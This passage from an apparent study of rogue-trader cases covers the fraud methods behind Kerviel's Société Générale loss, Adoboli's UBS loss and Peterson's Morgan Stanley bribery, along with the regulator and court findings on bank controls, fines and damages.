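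He also entered false provisions, the adjustments that staff make when a computer model misvalues a product. These seldom exceeded €1 million, but Kerviel's ranged from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he could remove his before then. The inspectors identified at least nine false provisions.

The inspectors' figures for one of his main portfolios show how the false trades worked together:

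| Month in 2007 | Result without the false trades | Effect of the false trades | Result in the bank's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | −€15.7 million | +€16.3 million | €0.6 million |
| February | +€45.0 million | −€44.0 million | €1.0 million |
| March | −€27.8 million | +€29.3 million | €1.4 million |

A manager who looked only at Kerviel's reported results saw small, steady profits. Leeson had hidden losses behind invented profits, but Kerviel also had to hide large gains, because they would have prompted questions about the positions that produced them.

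The false trades would go undetected only until somebody tried to confirm them. Kerviel therefore chose trades with a distant start date, which banks confirm only a few days before that date. He also used ClickOptions, a subsidiary, because its trades with the parent company needed no confirmation and accountants reconciled them once a month. Other trades carried a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name. He cancelled each trade before the check and replaced it with a new one, varying the type so that he rarely had to deal with the same staff twice. When staff asked questions, he lied, and seven times he backed the lie with a forged email.

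### The discovery and the loss

Kerviel's hidden positions in 2005 and 2006 never exceeded about €140 million. In late January 2007 he began to bet on a fall in European share indices, and by 30 June he had a position of €28 billion. At one point that summer he was losing about €2.5 billion, but he recovered. He built a second position of €30 billion in the autumn and ended the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet on a rise, buying €49 billion of index futures, more than one and a half times the bank's capital.

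The bank found that position through Kerviel's attempt to hide the previous year's profit. At the end of December he had eight false forwards (private contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date) with ClickOptions. In early January he changed the other party to Baader, a small outside firm, and the bank's risk systems then showed a very large sum that Baader might be unable to pay. An employee asked Kerviel about it on 8 January and later admitted not having understood his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades the next day, which cleared the alarm, and the risk department closed the matter.

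The accountants who calculated the bank's capital requirement were working from data from 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the eight trades. They raised the problem again on 15 January and kept asking when his explanations made no sense. Kerviel then said the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank and forged a confirmation. On Saturday 19 January the bank discovered that these trades were fictitious too. The risk department had seen the same trades a week earlier but had accepted their cancellation as an explanation.

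The bank sold the futures over three days from 21 January in a falling market, keeping its sales below a tenth of trading volume. It lost €6.4 billion. The published loss of €4.9 billion is that amount minus the hidden 2007 profit of €1.5 billion.

Kerviel's lawyers argued that the bank had caused much of this loss. They put the loss on paper at only €2.7 billion a week before the sale and said that the sale had added €3.6 billion. The Paris appeal court, whose reasoning the Cour de cassation (2014) reproduced, answered that the bank had to sell without delay because the position had pushed it below its minimum capital and it had to inform the market as soon as possible. The court also cited an analysis that found that, if the bank had waited, the loss would have averaged about €8 billion over the following months and exceeded €18 billion in October. Unlike the argument about capital, that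 analysis relies on hindsight.

### What managers and controllers noticed

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not fill the post until 1 April. In the meantime the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without any effective check, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main account. By the end of that month he had a futures position of €5.5 billion.

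The new manager, Eric Cordelle, had no trading experience. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its €125 million limit, but the false trades made it appear to. He did not regularly consult Eliot, the system that recorded every trade, or the tool that explained profits and losses. The inspectors thought that doing so would have exposed the fraud. Cordelle told the trial court that he had received two hours' training on Eliot and did not know how to use it. His superior, the head of Delta One, knew that he was inexperienced but gave him no written instructions until November.

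Kerviel's declared profits were another warning, even though he hid most of what he made. He declared €43 million for 2007, six times as much as in 2006 and 59 per cent of what his desk earned. He attributed €25 million of it to trading competitors' turbos, but when the inspectors reconstructed those trades one by one, they could account for only about €3 million. Nobody had examined the figure closely, though one senior manager had thought it large enough to ask Cordelle about it.

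In November 2007, Eurex, the German futures exchange, sent the bank two letters about Kerviel's trading. In one, Eurex mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures on the DAX, the German share index, within two hours. These were worth almost €1.2 billion. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and sent his answers to Cordelle to verify, but Cordelle did not react. Barings had likewise let Leeson draft its reply to the Singapore exchange. The bank has a partial excuse, because Eurex asked mainly about strategy and was wrong about the direction of some positions. Eurex also did not respond when the compliance department offered a conference call.

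The cash was harder to interpret. The bank paid margin to Fimat, its brokerage subsidiary, in one daily sum that covered many traders. Kerviel's main account generated about a quarter of the margin deposits his division owed Fimat in Frankfurt from April 2007, and as much as 60 per cent in early November. But the monthly breakdown of these costs went only to an executive five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail. In July, the head of Delta One learned that Kerviel's account had twice borrowed €500 million, and asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew the loans. Other Delta One accounts had balances just as large, so the amounts alone proved little. But they did not fit the work Kerviel was supposed to be doing, and his managers were best placed to notice that.

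The inspectors also went through e-mails between Kerviel and the control departments and found 74 alerts about his trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. In July 2007, for example, controllers noticed a transaction with a face value of €7 billion and a placeholder listed as the other party. The inspectors concluded that staff had nearly always followed the procedures. But the procedures required them to clear discrepancies, and few checked whether Kerviel's explanation was true or told a superior, even when the sums were enormous.

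The accounts for March and April 2007 showed mismatches of €94 million and €142.8 million. Kerviel blamed the way the system valued turbos that had just hit their barriers. One employee found this plausible and concluded that he was careless about recording his trades. She recalled that he had promised her champagne if they could solve the problem.

Two of Kerviel's superiors, the head of Delta One and the manager above him, heard about the accounting discrepancies in April and May 2007, and neither reacted. The controls produced a good deal of information about the fraud, but the bank failed to connect it. The Banking Commission, France's banking regulator, later noted that the bank had no system for spotting that one trader was responsible for so many discrepancies.

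### The trading assistant

In February 2008 the inspectors reported no sign that anyone had knowingly helped Kerviel, and the trade press ran the headline *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. Three months later the inspectors described "indications of internal collusion", and the headline was *SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice*.

The suspected accomplice was a trading assistant in the middle office who recorded Kerviel's trades. According to Société Générale's inspectors, he had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each, including the one of €1.5 billion in January 2008. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The inspectors estimated the hidden profit on that date at €1,487 million, and they thought nobody could have reached the assistant's figure without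 knowing about the false trades. They could not question him while the criminal investigation continued, so they left it to the courts to decide whether he was an accomplice.

The courts did not confirm the suspicion. Kerviel said that the assistant acted only on his instructions, but must have realised that some of the trades with ClickOptions were hiding open positions. The assistant said that he knew nothing of those positions and that committing billions of euros seemed inconceivable to him. The appeal court cited the assistant's evidence to support its finding that the bank had not known. It described Kerviel as the only person who had designed, started and carried out the fraud.

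That finding makes Kerviel the sole author of the scheme, but it helps the bank less than it might seem. The assistant belonged to the operations division, and his job included the first independent check on Kerviel's results. Other controllers also brought him their questions, and in July 2007 he answered one such question by passing on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. Either he understood the false entries and was helping the trader he was supposed to check, or he did not understand them and recorded a provision of €1.5 billion without a valid reason.

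### The Banking Commission's fine

In its first public statements, the bank stressed that it could measure market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. When the finance minister reported on the affair in February 2008, Société Générale (2008) replied that the report "does not call into question the systems used to manage market risk". The Banking Commission saw this focus on market risk as part of the problem. In its decision of 3 July 2008 (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008), it found that the bank had neglected operational risk, which includes fraud.

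The limits on Kerviel's desk applied to net positions, so a purchase of €30 billion and a sale of €30 billion counted as zero. This is a reasonable way to measure market risk if both trades are real. The desk had no limit on gross positions, which would have counted the two trades as €60 billion and drawn attention to their size whether or not they were real. The desk also exceeded its existing limits so often that the Commission thought they worked more as warnings than as binding rules.

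The Commission found several other breaches. Trading assistants formally reported to the operations division but in practice were not independent of the traders. Delta One traders could create, change and delete trades in the computer system because a project to prevent this had not yet reached their desk. The bank had been slow to introduce the better checks on confirmations and cancelled trades that its internal auditors had recommended. An internal report in late 2007 had warned that the control departments were short of staff.

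These findings go further than those of the bank's inspectors, who stressed that controllers had rarely broken the procedures. Both can be true, since staff can faithfully follow inadequate procedures. But the Commission held that the inadequate procedures themselves breached the bank's duties, and that the failures went beyond individual lapses and had allowed the fraud to grow. It also rejected the defence that management could not have fixed gaps it did not know about, ruling that under banking regulation this ignorance did not relieve the bank of responsibility.

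The Commission credited the bank for correcting its failings quickly, but still reprimanded it and fined it €4 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the loss. The decision mattered more to Kerviel, who could now cite a regulator's findings against the bank that was suing him.

### Kerviel's claim that his superiors knew

The Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel in October 2010 of abuse of trust, forgery, using forged documents and fraudulently entering data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. The Paris appeal court upheld the judgment in October 2012.

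Kerviel's account of what the bank knew changed over the years. He first said that it had known nothing, then that his superiors must have known about his positions, and later that they had known and let him continue because he was making money. On appeal he claimed that the entire management had plotted since 2006 to blame him for losses on American subprime mortgages.

The evidence for a plot was poor. In the week of 21 January 2008, an employee of Fimat noticed trades that exactly mirrored Kerviel's and suspected a connection with subprime losses. The trades came from the account the bank was using to sell off Kerviel's position, and the witness admitted that he had not known whose account it was. The appeal court added that such a plot would have failed if the market had moved in Kerviel's favour.

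More evidence supported the claim that his managers tolerated his trading. They let him bet on the direction of the market if he closed the position the same day, although this was not part of his job. When they discovered in 2005 that he had held a position of more than €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz overnight, they gave him an oral warning and left the profit out of his bonus. In April 2007, a controller's e-mail to two of his superiors described some of his trades as "fictitious". In January 2008, Cordelle noticed a cash surplus of about €1.4 billion in Kerviel's account and told him to lend it out, without asking where it had come from. Kerviel said he took this to mean that Cordelle knew.

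The appeal court accepted many of these facts but not the conclusion:

- **Same-day bets:** These involved at most a few hundred futures at a time. Permission for them could not cover positions of billions of euros that lasted for weeks.
- **The "fictitious" trades:** Kerviel had persuaded the controllers that the entries corrected a flaw in the computer system, so in that e-mail the word meant a technical adjustment.
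- **The trading records:** Kerviel's lawyers said that anyone could find his positions in Eliot "in three clicks". The court replied that supervisors worked from summaries, which the false trades had distorted. A bank witness said that it was possible to find anything in Eliot, but only for someone who knew what to look for.
- **The bonus:** Kerviel asked for €600,000 for 2007 and the bank offered him €300,000. The court thought this a strange way to treat somebody known to have made €1.4 billion.

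The argument about the bonus is not very strong, because managers who were secretly tolerating forbidden trades could hardly have rewarded them openly. Kerviel's own words were better evidence. He told investigators that his superiors would have made him close his position if he had not hidden it. He was also visibly afraid of discovery. In December 2007, after the letters from Eurex, a friend suggested that he take a holiday, and he replied that yes, he would take one in prison.

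The appeal court concluded that Kerviel's managers had never known about the positions, partly because it accepted that Cordelle did not understand the system and that controllers had believed explanations which later looked absurd. This evidence of the bank's ignorance was also evidence of poor supervision. It did not help Kerviel on the question of guilt, but it became important when the courts considered damages.

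### From €4.9 billion to €1 million

In 2012, French criminal courts did not reduce the damages for an intentional offence against property, even if the victim had been careless. One reason for this rule was to prevent a thief from keeping part of the proceeds because the owner had left the door open. The appeal court acknowledged that the Banking Commission had found clear control failures, but it applied the rule and awarded the bank €4,915,610,154. Kerviel's lawyers objected that this reason did not apply to him because he had kept none of the money.

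On 19 March 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld Kerviel's conviction but set aside the damages award. Kerviel had argued that a bank that knew of the trading, or should have known, could not be the victim of an abuse of trust. The court upheld the conviction because the lower court had found that the bank did not know and that Kerviel had hidden his activities from it. It abandoned the old rule on damages and set aside the award because the appeal court had ignored the bank's own faults. It sent that part of the case to the appeal court in Versailles.

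Under the ruling, Kerviel's lies were enough to make him guilty, even if a better-run bank would have caught him. But they did not entitle the bank to recover losses it had helped to cause.

At the Versailles hearing in June 2016, the public prosecutor argued that the bank could lose its right to full compensation because of its civil faults (News Economy Market, 2016). On 23 September, the court found Kerviel only "partially responsible" for the harm, which it still put at €4.9 billion (Cour de cassation, 2021). It ordered him to pay €1 million (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2018).

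The bank thus recovered about 0.02 per cent of its loss. Its damages were cut far more than those of the Barings subsidiary in its case against Deloitte, even though Deloitte had only been negligent and Kerviel had acted deliberately. But Kerviel could never have paid anything close to €4.9 billion, so the size of the award was largely symbolic for both sides. The percentage should therefore not serve as a general measure of how much a careless firm must bear. The principle that a deliberate wrongdoer can rely on the victim's carelessness to reduce damages is more useful, but it governs what a firm can recover from its own trader, not what it owes to outsiders the trader has harmed.

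The size of the award also mattered for tax. The bank had deducted the loss from its taxable profits and received a refund of €1.147 billion in 2009. Kerviel's lawyers put the benefit at about €1.7 billion and argued that the bank was not entitled to it. They relied on decisions of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which allow a company to deduct a loss from an employee's fraud only if its leaders did not know about the fraud and did not cause the loss through a manifest failure to organise the company's controls. The lawyers cited the Banking Commission's findings as proof of such a failure.

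The bank replied that it had followed the tax rules and that any damages it received from Kerviel would count as taxable income. In 2012 the appeal court agreed that the refund should not reduce his debt, and it declined to judge whether the tax authorities had been right to allow the deduction. The Versailles judgment later weakened both of the bank's arguments. With damages of only €1 million, the bank would have almost nothing to add back to its taxable income, and the court had made it bear nearly all of the loss because of its own faults. The tax test is narrower, though, because it concerns the conduct of the company's leaders, and a bank can be at fault through the failings of much more junior staff.

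## UBS, 2011: Kweku Adoboli at a bank that had already studied the risk

In September 2011, UBS found out that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London branch, had lost $2.3 billion. Its operational risk staff had reviewed the bank's exposure to rogue traders in July 2008, six months after Société Générale announced its loss from Jérôme Kerviel's trading. They suggested a separate review of the business in which Adoboli worked, but in 2010 decided it was unnecessary.

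The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, set out this history when it fined UBS in November 2012. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), the 2008 reviewers accepted that UBS could not prevent unauthorised trading entirely. They found nothing that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period, but they listed four matters that needed attention. In December 2010, a follow-up review concluded that the bank had dealt with all four:

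| Concern in 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | What happened in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | A new computer system, the Supervisory Control Portal, had improved this | The report on the desk's fund trades went to a former supervisor |
| Supervisors of traders lacked useful information | The portal had helped here too | The report on futures did not work until 26 August |
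| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Operations staff helped traders to clear breaks and seldom questioned their explanations |
| The exchange-traded funds business was complex and might need its own review | Internal audit had recently covered the desk, so no review was needed | The desk lost $2.3 billion |

The follow-up review seems to have given the bank credit for installing a system and training its staff, without much evidence that either had worked. A month after the loss, UBS (2011) further undermined the review's conclusion by telling American regulators that two sets of controls had not been effective on 31 December 2010. Staff were supposed to confirm with the other party any share trade due to settle more than 15 days later, but this control was not operating. The checks on trades between the bank's own desks did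 not work properly. Adoboli exploited both gaps. Investigators later traced his methods of concealment back to December 2008, five months after the first review, although the sums were much smaller then.

UBS gave the FSA the findings of the 2008 review, and the regulator was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. The notice mentions no later check by the FSA on whether the plans had worked.

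### How Adoboli hid his positions

Adoboli worked on a desk of four traders who dealt in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The desk could also trade with the bank's own money. After a reorganisation in April 2011, its limits were a net position of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli far exceeded these limits by trading futures on American and European share indices. The trial judge said in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (2012) that the bank at one stage risked losing $11.8 billion, more than 200 times the overnight limit.

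Like Kerviel, Adoboli entered false trades that appeared to offset his real ones. The front office's risk system accepted a futures trade with another part of UBS even if the trader named the other party only as "internal". It did not create a matching entry for any other desk, which let Adoboli record trades that had no other side. He also delayed entering real futures trades in the risk system, which distorted its profit and loss figures until he did. His false trades also included ETF trades, some with delayed settlement dates and some at prices far from the market price. The bank had no automatic filter for strange prices or very large trades.

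### Supervisors and operations staff

Until April 2011 the desk's supervisor sat near the traders in London. The reorganisation moved the desk into the Global Synthetic Equities division and gave it a supervisor in New York. UBS planned to transfer the support and control staff in phases but had not finished by September. The old supervisor kept receiving reports of cancelled, amended and late ETF trades. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), which investigated UBS with the FSA, found that he acknowledged warnings about the desk even though he was no longer responsible for it. The portal's report on futures began to work on 26 August, but it went only to the traders on the desk.

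Between 23 June and 15 July, the desk broke its limits four times. Managers knew about all four breaches, so UBS could not blame concealment for how they responded. On one occasion Adoboli told his New York supervisor that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million, and the supervisor congratulated him. According to the FSA, the supervisor also made clear that the desk needed permission for such positions and informed his own boss, but FINMA stressed that the reminder about permission came only later. On another occasion Adoboli asked for permission to exceed his limit overnight. Nobody took any specific action over the other two breaches.

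The desk's revenue was also a warning. It rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers had reason to expect some growth because they had raised the desk's limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits did, and they did not ask where the extra revenue came from. The finance staff who checked the desk's results did not ask for a detailed explanation either, although the desk's end-of-day positions could not account for the profits.

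The operations staff who handled the desk's breaks saw their main role as helping the traders. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders themselves, which may have made them less willing to challenge the front office. Junior staff also expected many breaks from this desk, so another one did not seem unusual. A daily check showed one of Adoboli's internal futures trades as an exception from mid-July until he reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation and told nobody more senior.

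On 19 August, Adoboli's supervisor learned of breaks on futures trades that had only one side. Adoboli gave the odd explanation that he was building a position for a fund provider, had been too busy to record the ETFs and had entered internal futures in their place. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true. They should have checked whether the trades existed.

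### Finance, risk and internal audit

The second line of defence included Product Control, the finance staff who checked traders' profits and losses. If a trader says a booking error has distorted the day's result, Product Control can suspend the amount, which means leaving it out until somebody corrects the error. Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion in August 2011, about thirty times the desk's revenue in its best quarter. A junior controller neither challenged them adequately nor passed them to a superior. Until 18 August, the daily report did not show suspensions separately, so a more senior reader could easily have missed them.

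The month-end balance sheet check for July was more successful at first, revealing a break of 209 million Swiss francs on Adoboli's desk. The break was still open on 11 August, when staff were due to finish the check. They reported it to senior people in the division on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli to explain it on 24 August. A risk committee discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break on 31 August, and operations staff confirmed the next day that the positions were flat. The staff had followed a sensible procedure, but it ended when the break disappeared, which Adoboli could bring about himself.

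FINMA added that the control departments never combined their information. UBS also assessed operational risk largely through a yearly, questionnaire-like self-assessment by traders and controllers.

The third line, internal audit, had noticed some of the relevant weaknesses. In June 2010 the auditors found that UBS did not make sure that desk supervisors always received the reports they needed, which is what went wrong when Adoboli's desk moved in April 2011. They also found that nobody in compliance monitored how supervisors used the portal to deal with irregular alerts. But they rated these problems as medium risk, so the findings did not go to the board's risk and audit committees. That rating also let the auditors close issues on the basis of documents, without testing whether the repairs worked, and they closed all of them.

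In July 2011 the auditors reported a more serious problem. Managers had not agreed who should check that the portal received complete data, or how it should filter late, cancelled and amended trades before producing alerts. The auditors called on senior leaders to act by 31 December 2011. UBS discovered Adoboli's losses three and a half months before that deadline.

### Which warnings came in time

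Tom Naratil, the chief financial officer, said that Adoboli's losses accelerated in August, reached $2 billion around the middle of the month and stayed close to that level until the bank found them, according to White and Bosley in *UBS equities heads quit as bank admits mistakes*. The meeting on 24 August therefore came too late to save most of the money, although the open positions could still have lost much more. UBS's best chance to prevent the loss was to act on the warnings in June and July. By mid-July, it knew about the rising revenue and all four limit breaches. It also had unexplained differences between its records, which FINMA said sometimes exceeded $1 billion from June onwards.

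UBS's chief executive, Oswald Grübel, came close to claiming that the bank had been helpless, though its formal statements in September did not. According to Swissinfo, he said that he did not feel guilty and that when someone acts with criminal energy, "you can't do anything about it". He resigned on 24 September, DW (2011) reported. Within weeks his successor, Sergio Ermotti, told staff in a memo that the bank's systems had detected "unauthorised or unexplained activity" but that people had not investigated it sufficiently. Computer Weekly's *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti* quotes the memo.

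Ermotti's version fits the regulators' evidence far better. FINMA concluded that UBS would have detected the fraud sooner if its controls had been sound. That leaves open whether any bank could have stopped Adoboli from making his first false entry, but UBS could have avoided a loss of $2.3 billion without stopping that entry.

### The FSA's fine

The FSA found that UBS had breached two of its Principles for Businesses, the general rules for every firm it regulated. Principle 3 required a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs, with adequate systems for managing risk. The FSA applied it to problems such as the faulty portal and the system that accepted one-sided trades. Principle 2 required a firm to work with "due skill, care and diligence". The FSA applied this to how people used the controls, including managers who let limit breaches pass and controllers who accepted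 the suspensions.

Both principles impose a duty of control, so the FSA did not have to prove that anyone senior knew about Adoboli's positions. The FSA relied heavily on an independent investigation that UBS had commissioned at the two regulators' request. UBS settled early, so no tribunal tested the findings.

The FSA calculated the fine in five steps:

| Step | What the FSA decided | Running total |
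|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove any financial benefit from the breach | It identified none | £0 |
| 2. Measure the seriousness | 15 per cent of the division's revenue over 12 months | £42.4 million |
| 3. Weigh aggravating and mitigating factors | No change overall | £42.4 million |
| 4. Increase the fine if it is too small to deter | No increase | £42.4 million |
| 5. Reduce the fine for an early settlement | 30 per cent off | £29.7 million |

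The 15 per cent rate was for a level 4 breach. The FSA chose that level because UBS's controls had serious weaknesses, the loss had put market confidence at risk and the failings had created opportunities for crime. The second step implies revenue of about £283 million for Global Synthetic Equities, excluding Adoboli's losses. If the FSA had included them, the division would have had no positive revenue on which to base a fine, and UBS would have benefited from the size of its loss. Because the formula depends on revenue and not on harm, the fine was only about 2 per cent of the loss.

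At the third step, the FSA counted two facts against UBS. First, it had fined the bank £8 million in 2009 for poor supervision in a different London business, and UBS had not properly considered whether other businesses had the same problem. Second, Adoboli had been using his concealment methods since 2008. In the bank's favour, the FSA noted that no client or other outsider had lost money and that UBS was the victim of fraud. It also gave the bank credit for reporting promptly, co-operating, taking disciplinary action and spending about £16 million on the investigation.

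A victim can reasonably receive some credit. UBS had already borne the whole loss, which gave it a strong reason to improve its controls even without a fine, and a deceived firm is less blameworthy than one that breaks the rules on purpose. But being deceived did not excuse UBS for failing in its duty to guard against deception. The FSA did not give each factor a separate value, so nobody can work out how much being the victim reduced UBS's fine. A firm whose trader or AI system harmed outsiders would have a weaker case for the same leniency.

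### The trial

Five days before the FSA's notice, a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

Adoboli had admitted making the false entries but denied being dishonest or a rogue trader. Fox Business' *UBS bosses influenced my trading, says accused trader* reports his testimony that everything he did was meant to make profits for UBS. He said a senior executive, Yassine Bouhara, had told him in April 2011 to keep pushing the boundaries until he got "a slap on the back of the wrist". He also said he had expected the market to fall that summer, but that colleagues had pressed him until he gave in and, on 1 July, began betting on a rise. In Financial Planning's *UBS Overlooked Limits When Trade Made Money, Adoboli Lawyer Says*, his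 lawyer argues that the bank ignored its own rules as long as a trader made money.

Some evidence supported Adoboli. Raghavan's *Manager tells court of 'risk seeking' on UBS desk* reports that John DiBacco, his American manager, had told investigators that the London trading floor had a "risk-seeking, and not risk-averse" culture. The East London Advertiser reported DiBacco's evidence that more senior managers had warned him not to "stifle" the traders. UBS had sacked DiBacco by then, so he had a reason to pass the blame upwards. But FINMA also criticised the bank for giving pay rises and bonuses to a trader who had repeatedly broken its compliance rules, and for accepting him onto a junior management programme.

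Adoboli's concealment weakened his defence. The prosecutor, Sasha Wass, asked why he had hidden the risk if he was honest. She also pointed out that he had mentioned none of his later defences in his e-mail confessing to the bank, as Financial Planning's *UBS Didn’t Turn ‘Blind Eye’ to Adoboli’s Trades, Prosecutor Says* reports. An aggressive culture could explain why he took larger positions, and perhaps why he expected forgiveness for a small breach, but not why he needed false trades to hide billions of dollars from managers who supposedly approved. DiBacco testified that he had telephoned Adoboli in late July and ordered him to cut the risk.

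The jury probably split its verdict because the offences require different intentions, even though the false entries were part of the fraud. Dishonestly exposing an employer to a risk of loss can be fraud by abuse of position, but the false accounting charges depended on a purpose of personal gain. Mr Justice Keith suspected that the jury was not sure Adoboli had made the entries mainly to enrich himself, but warned that the acquittals did not necessarily mean the entries might have been honest. Adoboli's solicitors, Bark & Co (2012), went further and read the acquittals as a sign that he had acted for the bank's benefit. Juries in England do not give reasons, so neither reading can be confirmed.

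The judge accepted that Adoboli had started out mainly to make profits for the bank, with his bonus and career as secondary aims, and that others had persuaded him to bet on a rise. Neither point made the trading authorised, and the judge considered a rogue trader to be somebody who ignores the rules designed to manage risk. But Adoboli's initial aim of making profits for the bank would have helped an outsider who sued UBS for vicarious liability.

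The Court of Appeal refused Adoboli permission to appeal in 2014 and called the case against him "in truth overwhelming", as The Independent's *Rogue trader Kweku Adoboli sentenced to prison loses appeal bid* reported. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA, banned him from the industry in 2015.

### FINMA's restrictions and the action against staff

As soon as the loss became known, FINMA banned UBS's investment bank from buying other businesses and required it to seek approval for new ventures that would make its operations more complex. FINMA also capped the risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) of the investment bank and the London branch, which limited how much risky business each could do. The caps were to tighten over time. In November 2012 FINMA added an independent investigator to oversee the repairs, to be followed by an audit firm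 that would test whether they worked. UBS had lacked convincing evidence that its earlier repairs worked when it declared them complete in 2010.

UBS punished some of its own staff. The co-heads of its equities business resigned in October 2011, and White and Bosley reported that eight people in that business faced disciplinary action. The bank took back bonuses and withheld half the deferred pay of the people involved. This came to more than £34 million, which was more than UBS paid the FSA.

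In 2014 the FCA banned John Hughes, the most senior trader on Adoboli's desk. Its *Final Notice* (2014) concerns an undeclared fund of trading profits that Adoboli called the "Umbrella". Adoboli held some profits back and released them on bad days to make the desk's results look smoother. Hughes learned of the fund in January 2011 and felt "a bit sick", but within weeks he was supporting it. He suggested how to divide each day's profit between the Umbrella and the official results, and in April he asked for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. He usually reported the desk's results to management, and admitted he was "lying every day".

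Hughes's admissions weaken the claim that Adoboli acted alone, but Hughes believed no manager above him knew about the Umbrella, which supports the claim that the two men deceived the bank. Fox Business' *British regulator bans former UBS trader over Adoboli losses* described the ban as a punishment for inadequate supervision of a junior colleague, but the FCA's stated ground was dishonesty. The case therefore did not test whether a regulator could hold an honest but careless manager personally responsible, a question that later rules on senior managers addressed more directly.

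## Morgan Stanley and Knight Capital, 2012: an employee the firm could disown and a program it could not

Investigators at Barings, Société Générale and UBS confirmed in each case that a trader had lied, but found that the bank could have stopped him much sooner. Two American cases from 2012 were different. When Morgan Stanley blamed one executive in Shanghai for bribery, prosecutors believed it and did not charge the bank. Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm, had no dishonest employee to blame. It lost more than $460 million because its staff had installed a trading program incorrectly, and the regulator held the firm responsible.

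### Garth Peterson's secret stake

Garth Peterson ran the Shanghai office of Morgan Stanley's real estate business until the bank dismissed him in 2008. In April 2012 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal accounting controls. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the American law against bribing foreign officials, requires listed companies to maintain such controls. These must give "reasonable assurances" that, among other things, transactions follow management's instructions, but they don't have to guarantee it, which later helped the bank.

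The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against Garth Peterson* (2012) sets out charges concerning an apartment tower in Shanghai. In 2004 a Morgan Stanley fund wanted to buy the tower but needed the consent of Yongye, a property company owned by one of the city's district governments. Yongye had already agreed to sell to another bank, but one of its senior executives, an old friend of Peterson's, gave the consent anyway. Morgan Stanley then considered selling Yongye a small share of the tower to keep its goodwill. Peterson argued for the sale, reminding colleagues in November 2005 that "YY", the office's nickname for Yongye, "gave us this deal."

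Peterson actually intended the share for the executive and himself. In March 2006 a shell company called Asiasphere paid about $2.9 million for 12 per cent of the tower, at its 2004 price. The executive owned 47 per cent of Asiasphere, while Peterson and a Canadian lawyer owned the rest. Because the tower had gained value since 2004, the executive made an immediate paper profit of about $2.88 million. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of bribery cases, Peterson also arranged a $2.2 million finder's fee on a separate development for an investor, who passed $1.6 million of it to him. Peterson gave nearly $700,000 of that to the official.

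For about 18 months, Peterson and the lawyer told Morgan Stanley that Asiasphere belonged to Yongye. When a superior asked in March 2005, Peterson said that Yongye would be the buyer. In August 2006, after the sale, another employee asked who owned Asiasphere, and the lawyer replied in writing that Yongye owned all of it. The answer was plausible because Yongye already did legitimate business through two other offshore companies.

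Société Générale discovered that Kerviel's story was false when it checked with the bank he had named. The same kind of check would have helped Morgan Stanley less, because the obvious people to ask were the executive and the lawyer, who were both part of the scheme. Morgan Stanley even had documented grounds for trusting them. When it investigated one of Yongye's genuine offshore companies, an international law firm had reviewed 50 documents from the lawyer and interviewed people on both men's side of the business. Somebody else at Yongye might have told the truth, but nothing in the charges suggests that Morgan Stanley asked anyone else.

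### The decision not to charge the bank

Prosecutors could have charged Morgan Stanley too, as a commentary on the legal website JD Supra points out. American law extends vicarious liability to crimes under a doctrine called respondeat superior, and Peterson had been winning business for the bank as well as enriching himself.

The Department of Justice nevertheless declined to bring any enforcement action against the bank. Its press release about the plea, *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty*, explains that the bank had maintained controls that provided reasonable assurances that its employees were not bribing officials, had reported the matter voluntarily, and had co-operated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, did not charge the bank either and called Peterson a "rogue employee" (SEC, 2012).

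Prosecutors described Morgan Stanley's controls in unusual detail. The bank had trained Peterson on the FCPA at least seven times and sent him at least 35 reminders to comply. He had certified in writing that he was complying. In 2004, according to the SEC, a compliance officer told him that Yongye's employees counted as government officials. The bank employed more than 500 compliance officers, ran a hotline that took calls in Chinese, monitored transactions and audited randomly chosen staff in high-risk areas.

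Morgan Stanley also had checks that did not depend on Peterson's honesty. If a payment exceeded the contract amount, one employee had to draft a new contract, another had to request the money, and a third, a vice-president or above, had to approve it. If the money came from one of the bank's property funds, finance staff also had to agree. Before earlier deals with Yongye, the bank had searched government and court records, visited the company's offices, telephoned it under a pretext and run criminal background checks on its principals.

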